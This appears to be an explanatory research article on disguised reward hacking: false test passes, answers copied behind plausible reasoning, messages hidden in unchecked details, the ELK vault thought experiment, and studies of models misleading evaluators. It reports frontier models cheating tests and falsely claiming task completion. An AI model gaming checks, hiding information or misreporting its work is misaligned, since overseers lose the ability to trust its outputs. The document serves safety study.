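# Reward hacks that look like intended behaviour, and how they might be detected

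## What is a reward hack that looks like intended behaviour?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. In one well-known case, OpenAI researchers trained a program to earn points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, assuming that a program that scored well would also finish the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, recounts that the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

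Anyone who watches that boat for a minute can see the problem, but a reward hack is much harder to spot when the output looks like what the designers wanted. The same collection has an early example from a 2017 experiment, in which people compared video clips of a robot claw and picked the one that came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from one camera. The program learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding something, and the people approved. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

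The *intended behaviour* is what the designers want, such as a claw that grasps or a program that works. They can rarely train on that directly, so they train on a *training objective*, a score that stands in for it. The *checker* is whatever assigns the score, such as a suite of tests, a human rater or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

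A *reward hack* is a solution that scores well on the training objective without being the intended behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a small environment for studying the problem, writes this as R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0, meaning that the solution gets full marks from the checker and none against the original problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which compares whole ways of behaving instead of single attempts. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all (possibly randomised) behaviours, this is possible only if the two rewards rank every behaviour identically or one of them is constant. A constant reward provides no training signal, so almost any usable proxy can be hacked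 in principle, though the theorem doesn't show how often training leads to a hack.

A *disguised reward hack* is one that the checker, and usually a human reviewer too, cannot tell from the intended behaviour.

### An open hack

Suppose a team is training a coding model, and one task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates. A checker runs the function on a dozen pairs of dates and gives the model a reward of 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. The team wants a function that works for any two dates.

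The crudest way to get a reward of 1 is to delete the tests or rewrite them so that they always pass. *Countdown-Code* gives the model write access to the file that holds the checking code, so the model can make it return "True" whatever the solution. A wrong solution then gets the reward, but a person who compares the files before and after can see the tampering.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reviewed its own coding model's attempts at training tasks and flagged tampering with the tests' expected answers in 3.7 percent of them and with the evaluation code in 8.3 percent. Those attempts passed 47 and 41 percent of the time, respectively, against 60 percent for the model overall. This is only a correlation, and a model may well tamper mostly on tasks it is already failing. Still, open tampering was not a reliable way to score in this environment, which its builders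 had partly hardened.

### Four disguised ones

**A wrong program can happen to pass its tests.** Suppose the model writes a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The real calendar skips the leap day in 1900 and 2100 but keeps it in 2000, so the function is correct for dates between 1901 and 2099. If the team chose only recent dates, the function passes all twelve tests. This is a *false pass*, a bad output that the checker accepts. To recognise it, an observer has to know the right answer for some input the tests leave out. In practice, the observer needs a correct program to compare with or knowledge of the rule that the test writer forgot.

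Real training data contains such programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 bug fixes beside their reference fixes. All had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. Every fix differed from the reference in its text, and 169 (19.4 percent) also behaved differently on an input described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 60 of these (6.9 percent of the 873) to be wrong fixes and most of the rest to be harmless, such as a change in the order of results. The 6.9 percent figure is a rough rate, because it ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on which model reviews and how the verdicts are combined, and no human labelled any case. The individual patches are easier to judge. One removed a login service's check for a secure connection. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned hard-coded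 answers from a table.

Rajan also ran the reverse experiment, asking a strong model for patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. When the model could not see the reference fix, 28 of the 91 passing patches it offered as cheats were actually the reference fix. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence of whether a patch is a real fix or a cheat, and the model that wrote the patch can apparently misclassify it.

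**A model can reach a right answer by a shortcut and present sound-looking reasoning for it.** Suppose the project's stored history contains a correct version of the day-counting function. The model finds it, copies it, and writes out a derivation of the leap-year rule. The program and the derivation are both correct, but the model didn't use the derivation to write the program, and it may fail on the next task, where there is nothing to copy. The Qwen Team flagged retrieval of an existing solution in 4.3 percent of attempts, and those attempts passed 72 percent of the time, well above the model's average.

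A reasoning model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call a hack explicit when the chain of thought reveals it and implicit when the chain of thought looks benign. To produce implicit hacks, they planted the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, labelled as the problem's ID number, and trained small models until they outscored models trained without the planted answer. The models learned to copy the ID while still writing what looked like ordinary working. In some cases, the working contained a mistake that happened to lead to the planted answer.

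When a model copies a leaked answer, the answer is correct, so checking it against a reference solution won't reveal the hack. An observer needs to know what the model would have answered without the leak. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) therefore defines a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes with the hint present and fails with it removed. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, replacing the hint with a wrong one. A model that could solve the problem but copies out of habit will pass when the hint is removed but fail when it is wrong. Both tests require the observer to know where the leak is. Sometimes there is no leak to remove. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice and true/false questions, where a model can happen to pick the right option and supply plausible reasoning for it.

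**A correct program can have unchecked details that serve another purpose.** Many different day-counting functions are correct. They can differ in variable names, layout and which outside package they load. The tests don't check these choices, which are called the *free parameters* of the task. A model could consistently pick a package with a known security weakness, or use the spacing of its comments to carry a message to another copy of itself. Comparing the function's answers with those of a reference program would reveal no errors. An observer would have to know the purpose of the choices, which may depend on something outside the program or show up only across many programs.

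The coding version is hypothetical as told here, but an image system called CycleGAN did something with the same structure in a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell. It learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. Its score depended partly on the map looking like a map and partly on the recovered photograph matching the original. A plain map has no room for a photograph's detail, but the network hid the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people cannot see. For example, a patch of roof that was flat grey on the map had its black dots again in the recovered photograph. The map looked fine, so detecting the hack required knowing that the other half of the system used the hidden pattern to recover the photograph.

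**A reward hack that looks like intended behaviour can be a policy that behaves as intended on every training input but differs elsewhere.** A *policy* is how a model responds to every input it might receive. If every training task comes with thorough, correct tests, then "write a correct program" and "write whatever satisfies the tests" produce the same code on every task. If a user later supplies a test in which a typo gives April 31 days, a model with the first policy points out the error, while a model with the second writes a calendar with a 31-day April.

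In this case the score was correct on every training task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such failures from flawed specifications for this reason. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive biases and on chance. In one of the paper's examples, a language model saw ten sample dialogues, each about an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknowns, and learned to ask for the values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right.

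An observer cannot expose a policy like this by collecting more samples of its behaviour on training inputs. The observer has to know either what the model does on inputs that training never covered or what inside the model produces the good behaviour. One example is the "human simulator", a hypothetical model that reports what a human checker would believe instead of what is true, because its reports match a truthful model's wherever the checker is right.

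### Why none of this requires an intention to deceive

A reward hack can be disguised without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at the day-counting task, 40 pass, and 15 of those 40 use the every-fourth-year rule. All 40 receive a reward of 1, so the update makes all 40 more likely, without distinguishing the 15 from the other 25. Training also reinforces a copied answer together with the respectable reasoning around it, because both appeared in the same passing attempt. CycleGAN's hidden pattern resulted from a score for matching photographs, and a system of that kind has no concept of a reader to fool.

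*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which a model used for scoring happened to rate outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs that didn't. The models trained on those scores began mentioning such creatures, and their outputs were then used to train further models. In coding, too, a model might always mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about rewards, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes.

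Selection is enough to produce such hacks, but current models sometimes also hack knowingly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited its scoring code while showing awareness that users would not want this. Højmark and colleagues found something closer to a motive when they gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. The copies' behaviour followed those beliefs more strongly at later stages of training. When one training checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and found a stray note implying that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

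A model's motive matters a lot for predicting what it will do next, but it doesn't determine whether a given output is a hack, and organisations that have to label such cases leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated, not on what the model intended.

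### Two things people call "reward hacking"

The LessWrong essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that writers call "reward hacking". In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Whether this has happened depends on both the model and the score used to train it. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, for instance by overwriting a user's tests. An observer can see this in a finished model without knowing anything about its training. METR's report uses "reward hacking" in this second sense. DeepMind (2020) preferred "specification gaming", meaning behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compared it to a student copying homework to get the right answers.

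The two often occur together, as when a coding model earns its training reward by rigging tests and then keeps rigging them for users. But either can occur alone. A model that learns to flatter because raters like flattery has exploited a flawed reward without gaming any stated task. Conversely, the essay cites work in which models learned to game tests although every training label was correct, and work in which training on documents *about* reward hacking was enough to induce it. The author would reserve "reward hacking" for the first phenomenon.

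It is also unclear what the model is aiming for. Alex Turner, in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that the observed cases are almost all unintended solutions to tasks, such as hardcoded test answers, rather than attempts to maximise the reward signal for its own sake. He adds that different motivations can produce identical behaviour, so the cases alone can't show which motivation is present. The LessWrong essay likewise said that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet observed a "reward seeker". The results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that this claim is out of date, at least for checkpoints partway through training, although their measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

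Here, "reward hack" means a solution that scores well on the training objective without being the intended behaviour. This is slightly wider than the essay's first sense, because it includes a policy that scores perfectly on the training inputs but still isn't the intended one. Task gaming by a finished model is evidence that training may have rewarded something similar, but confirming this requires examining the training itself.

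## Why would training find an imitation instead of the intended behaviour?

The game-playing agent that ran right instead of going for the coin had learned an imitation that scored as well in training as the intended behaviour. Sometimes an imitation scores slightly higher. The best-known worked example of how training could produce an imitation is a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what their designers intend.

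### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many locks, motors and other devices for a person to operate well, so the owner uses an AI system. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will probably record next. Another model scores that video as a person would. A search procedure compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

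The checker is a person who cannot follow most of these sequences and can judge only the video. If the vault stops a thief, the video shows the diamond on its pedestal. The vault could also let the thief leave with the diamond and feed the camera an old recording. This is a disguised reward hack, because the video looks the same and gets the same score.

The predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its activations (the numbers it computes internally), or it could not predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were truthful, the owner could reject every plan that loses the diamond, even without understanding how the tampering works.

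The reporter needs training too, and people can supply only the answers they know. So they let a weak AI operate the vault in ways that are easy to follow. They then label what happened and train the reporter on those labels, hoping it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Once some values are known, the net gives probabilities for the rest. The two nets contain different variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

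The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents. Once the predictor has computed what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether that point is in the vault or in the bag. This gives the value of the person's variable, which the direct translator uses to answer.

The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the video. It takes the earlier video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and feeds them into a copy of the person's net to work out what the person would conclude. It uses nothing else that the predictor represents about the room.

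The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

| When | What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The doors lock and the thief gives up | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training | The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training | The thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand taping up a photograph | No | No |
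| After training | A fake feed replaces the camera's picture without a trace, and the thief takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, where a labeller who saw the video would wrongly write "yes". If training has produced the human simulator, the reporter adds no protection, and the search will still pick plans that fool a person.

### What could favour the human simulator

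**Labelling mistakes directly favour the imitation.** Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and in ten of them the thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy that the labellers miss. The direct translator answers "no" on those ten and is marked wrong. The human simulator makes the same mistake as the labellers and gets a perfect score.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, the labelling error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. If it needs a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion. They think careful labelling could get close to this. For example, trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, have a second AI point out what the labeller may have missed, and recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most.

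Language models do pick up mistakes in this way. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (*Iterative Label Refinement*, 2025) describes training models on the answers of smaller, weaker models, as a stand-in for unreliable human supervision. The trained models learned the errors too and performed much worse than they could have with correct labels. However, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point to earlier experiments in which a strong model avoided some of its weak teacher's mistakes. They suggest that errors persist when they follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, because learning the pattern raises the model's score a lot and adds little complexity.

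**A preference for simple solutions may also favour the imitation.** Even with perfect labels, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps) tends to find simpler solutions first. The human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator when the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between the two sets of concepts, but that dictionary gets longer as they move further apart. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, but the size of that model is fixed.

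Christiano and colleagues work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a toy universe where each cell in a grid is alive or dead and changes by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this universe see only counts of live cells and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as a group of five cells that drifts diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the people's own rules for how objects move and collide, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the shorter program.

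**A preference for fast solutions has a less certain effect.** In the same toy universe, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, so with large objects it can also be slower than the simulator. But the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, while the simulator has to run the human reasoning again for each video. The authors think a clever enough set of hard training questions might make simulation slower, but they leave this open.

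### Remedies and their counterexamples

After the report came out, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better ways to train the reporter. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The main prizes went to ideas that the counterexamples listed so far did not rule out, but none was a full solution. Most of the ideas in the report and the contest involve improving the data, penalising some feature of the human simulator, or rewarding answers that would be hard for a simulator to produce.

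If the problem is that labellers don't know what happened, better data could come from someone who does. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another, who watches the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the video. The operator's label is "no", so training penalises a reporter that simulates the observer.

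The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all hundred. It matches the direct translator on everything the operator can devise, but fails when a stronger AI exploits a fact about memory chips that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people such facts, but then the reporter could simulate a better-informed person. The worry is that gradient descent may learn useful regularities more efficiently than any process that has to explain them to people. With fixed resources, the predictor could then still use regularities that even the best-informed person hasn't learned.

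Adding sensors has a similar problem. One proposal was to install extra cameras and show the labellers their footage, which the AI is never asked to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a reporter could work out what all the cameras will show and then what a person would conclude from the footage. This need not be much harder than doing it for one camera.

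Trainers could also penalise a reporter for depending on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes events roughly in order and produces the finished video last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location, whereas a human simulator seems to need the whole video.

The counterexample is a patient robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor's early stages already imply that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A bad reporter can therefore output "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. It finishes earlier than an honest reporter and receives a smaller penalty.

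Another penalty could apply to reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator would work with any predictor that outputs video in the same format, while a direct translator works only with the predictor whose variables it translates. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to a different one. This description can be short if the predictor is simple, for example a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

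Some contestants proposed looking inside the reporter for a model of human behaviour, which a human simulator should contain. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could be so scrambled that nobody could extract or reuse that model. This raises the question of whether two mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart even by examining their internals.

**Rewards for consistency.** The human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers may be inconsistent across videos. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault stops the thief in 1 percent of cases and tampers with the camera in another 1 percent. Among plans that repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, the predictor represents that the camera feed is corrupted 49 percent of the time. A person can see the memory accesses but thinks they are harmless.

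Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A simulated person attributes each safe-looking video to either a real rescue or tampering, with equal odds. The simulator's answers therefore average about 25 percent for tampering and 25 percent for rescue, but almost never include both at once. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports 49 percent tampering and 1 percent rescue, with no sign that one rules out the other. Trainers could penalise answers in which the two events coincide less often than they would if unrelated.

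A bad reporter could respond by taking the simulator's answers, looking for patterns that a person would find suspicious, and adjusting the answers to remove them. It would have to work out where people's expectations are wrong, which might take more computation than translating honestly. The authors suggest that a medium-sized model, perhaps twice as large as the human one, could find enough of those errors without running a vastly larger predictor. They say this argument is far from conclusive, and it seems weaker than their argument about the patient robber.

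Trainers could try to favour the direct translator over the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. When two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one while in the other a thief has it and the feed is fake, the human simulator gives the same answer in both and the direct translator gives different answers.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines the result of a simulated dice roll. Suppose a person who watched the video would be 90 percent sure the diamond is safe. The reporter computes those odds and rolls the dice, so it answers "safe" in about nine predictor states out of ten and "stolen" in the rest. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but it is no more likely to answer "stolen" when a thief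 really has the diamond. On the training videos, where people are nearly certain, the dice would almost never change its answer.

Several contestants tried to rule out such dice rolls by rewarding the reporter only if its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. A reporter could get around this by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in answers nobody can check, such as a claim about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Contestants had ways to block the simple versions of this trick, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the remaining versions work only under an additional pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter can hide information.

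### How much the argument shows

These counterexamples are possible failures, with no estimate of how likely they are. This follows from the method Christiano and colleagues chose, in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" only has to describe one plausible case in which it fails. They focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards on stronger systems, with little time to replace it. They say only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find under the original proposal. They were fairly hopeful that a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50 percent.

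The simplicity argument needs a large gap between the model's concepts and human ones. If the gap is small, little translation is needed, and the direct translator may well be simpler than the imitation. The paper accepts that language models might think mostly in human concepts, but it also raises the possibility that models will become harder to understand as they improve.

The Alignment Research Center argues that a model made honest while it is weak may not stay honest as it is updated. The common optimistic view is that it will, because each update needs only a small change to how the reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into answers. But the center replies that the predictor may at some point develop a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The reporter would then need a whole new translation, and simulating a person might be simpler to add.

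Some readers think the name "human simulator" is misleading about what goes wrong. They argue that if the labels are correct, it is simpler for the reporter to work out the answer than to take the extra step of predicting what a person would say. In their view, the fault is that the reporter works out the answer from the video by its own reasoning instead of looking it up in the predictor. Training on questions that humans can answer develops that reasoning only to about the human level, so the reporter isn't capable of answering harder questions, and training it not to please people would not help.

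This seems right as a reading of the thought experiment, since the two reporters differ in where their answers come from, not in what they aim at. But labelling mistakes make the distinction matter again. On mislabelled examples, training penalises a reporter that reasons for itself but not one that models the labeller. The more consistent the mistakes are, the more likely training is to produce a reporter that actually predicts people's beliefs.

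Something like the self-reasoning reporter occurs in tools that use one language model to describe another model's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that the descriptions may often reflect the describing model's knowledge instead of the other model's.

### Experiments on trained models

Harris and colleagues tested whether a model would answer from its own knowledge or give the answer its rater wanted. They showed a small language model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In training, the model got a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for endorsing it. The value of *s* was drawn between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how much the rater liked agreement.

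After this training, the model wrongly agreed with the user in 47.9 percent of cases and was right in 51.5 percent, so nearly all of its errors were wrong agreements. The untrained model wrongly agreed about as often, in 47.4 percent of cases. The reward probably explains why training changed so little. If *s* was spread evenly over its range, endorsing a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. The experiment therefore shows a flawed reward failing to remove an existing habit of agreement rather than creating a new one.

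The researchers then trained other copies on prompts labelled with how suggestible the rater was. When they tested these copies with a label that had never appeared in training, for a rater who wasn't suggestible at all, wrong agreement fell to 21.6 percent and accuracy rose to 73.8 percent. So the model could often judge the sums correctly, but whether it did depended on the rater described in the prompt. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it went on agreeing.

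The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea, in which trainers label each answer with how careful its evaluator was, then ask the model for a perfect evaluator's answer. It objected that a model may learn the process that actually produced the labels, and behave badly when given a label that process could never produce. In the addition experiment, the model handled an unseen label well in most runs. But a person can check a one-digit sum, so the experiment doesn't test how a model handles facts that no rater could know.

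*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tries to do without the rater. Its method searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On small training sets, models trained on these labels can match models trained on correct ones. The method works only if the relevant concept is already salient to the model. When the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

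In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how methods perform when something else stands out more than the truth. They tried several label-free methods and the SmartVault recipe of training on easy questions and relying on the model to generalise to hard ones. One task was to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Almost every method sorted political statements more by political leaning than by truth, even when the prompt asked about truth.

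These results make it less likely that training will pick up a model's own sense of what is true by default, because what somebody believes, or which side they are on, can be easier to pick up. But the results are mixed. In one test, the researchers trained a small classifier on a language model's activations, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. When they used it to compare safe and malicious sequences of computer commands, it ranked the safe sequence higher 87 percent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so their experiments don't show which kind of reporter full training would produce. One response to that uncertainty is to flag answers that arise from an unfamiliar internal cause, regardless of which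 reporter training produces.

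## Do trained models already produce convincing work that is wrong?

The vault's owner approves a bad plan because the video looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real people make the same kind of mistake when judging the output of language models. It reported that training had made wrong answers more convincing. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of that experiment. AI companies now publish rates of cheating and false claims for far stronger models, but these rates include only the misbehaviour that somebody caught.

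### The 2024 experiment

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

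For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on a large public collection of chatbot comparisons.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for each problem, out of about 34. This reward agreed with a person's verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

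After training, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

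| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The last column gives the human evaluators' false-pass rates before and after RLHF, counting only problems that the model got wrong both times. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

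The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. For example, one began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and used better-sounding evidence, some of it made up. In one case the model invented statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

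After RLHF, the model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3 percent, yet evaluators easily found its error.

The evaluators seem to have worked at least as hard on the later programs, since they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

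### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two problems in the code for the question-answering half of the study. First, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after 482. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the questions, and it judged that in 86 to 88 percent of cases they did not. Second, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage.

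The model usually couldn't know the right answer, and the checker couldn't reward it for being right, so training could mainly improve how good the argument sounded. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

The critics then repeated the training for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 percent to about 50.

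They also cut the text again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. But the critics had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened even with the cuts. The new model or the added reasoning was apparently enough to prevent it. This undercuts Chandna and colleagues' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. Their definition is also narrow. It excludes a model that still guesses but argues for its guesses more persuasively. Only another study with human evaluators could detect that, and they did not run one.

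*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other information to rely on.

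The reply is partly right, because checkers often lack the relevant facts, as the vault's owner does. But in the vault example the AI knows what happened to the diamond, whereas here the model being trained usually didn't know the answer either. The question-answering result therefore shows what RLHF can do when neither the model nor the checker can tell which answers are correct. It is poor evidence about training in which the model has what it needs to be right.

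The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not repeat the programming experiment, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The result is still evidence, from one small model and ten students, that training against a couple of easy tests can produce wrong programs that also pass tests people write themselves. The critics don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

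### Cheating and false claims in 2026

Current models are far more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues trained. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites two figures as signs of trouble, both from system cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a model before release. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lies about having completed the task in 29 percent of samples.

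*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports that Anthropic gave models coding tasks that could not be solved honestly and counted how often they tried to cheat the tests. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did so 45.0 percent of the time by default. With an added instruction against such hacks, the rates fell to 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5, 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates as 37.5 percent by default and 20.0 percent with the instruction.

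All of these rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. If so, the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent is three attempts, which is too small to rank the models by their default rates. The drop from 45 to 12.5 percent would be 13 attempts, so the instruction probably did affect Opus 4.7.

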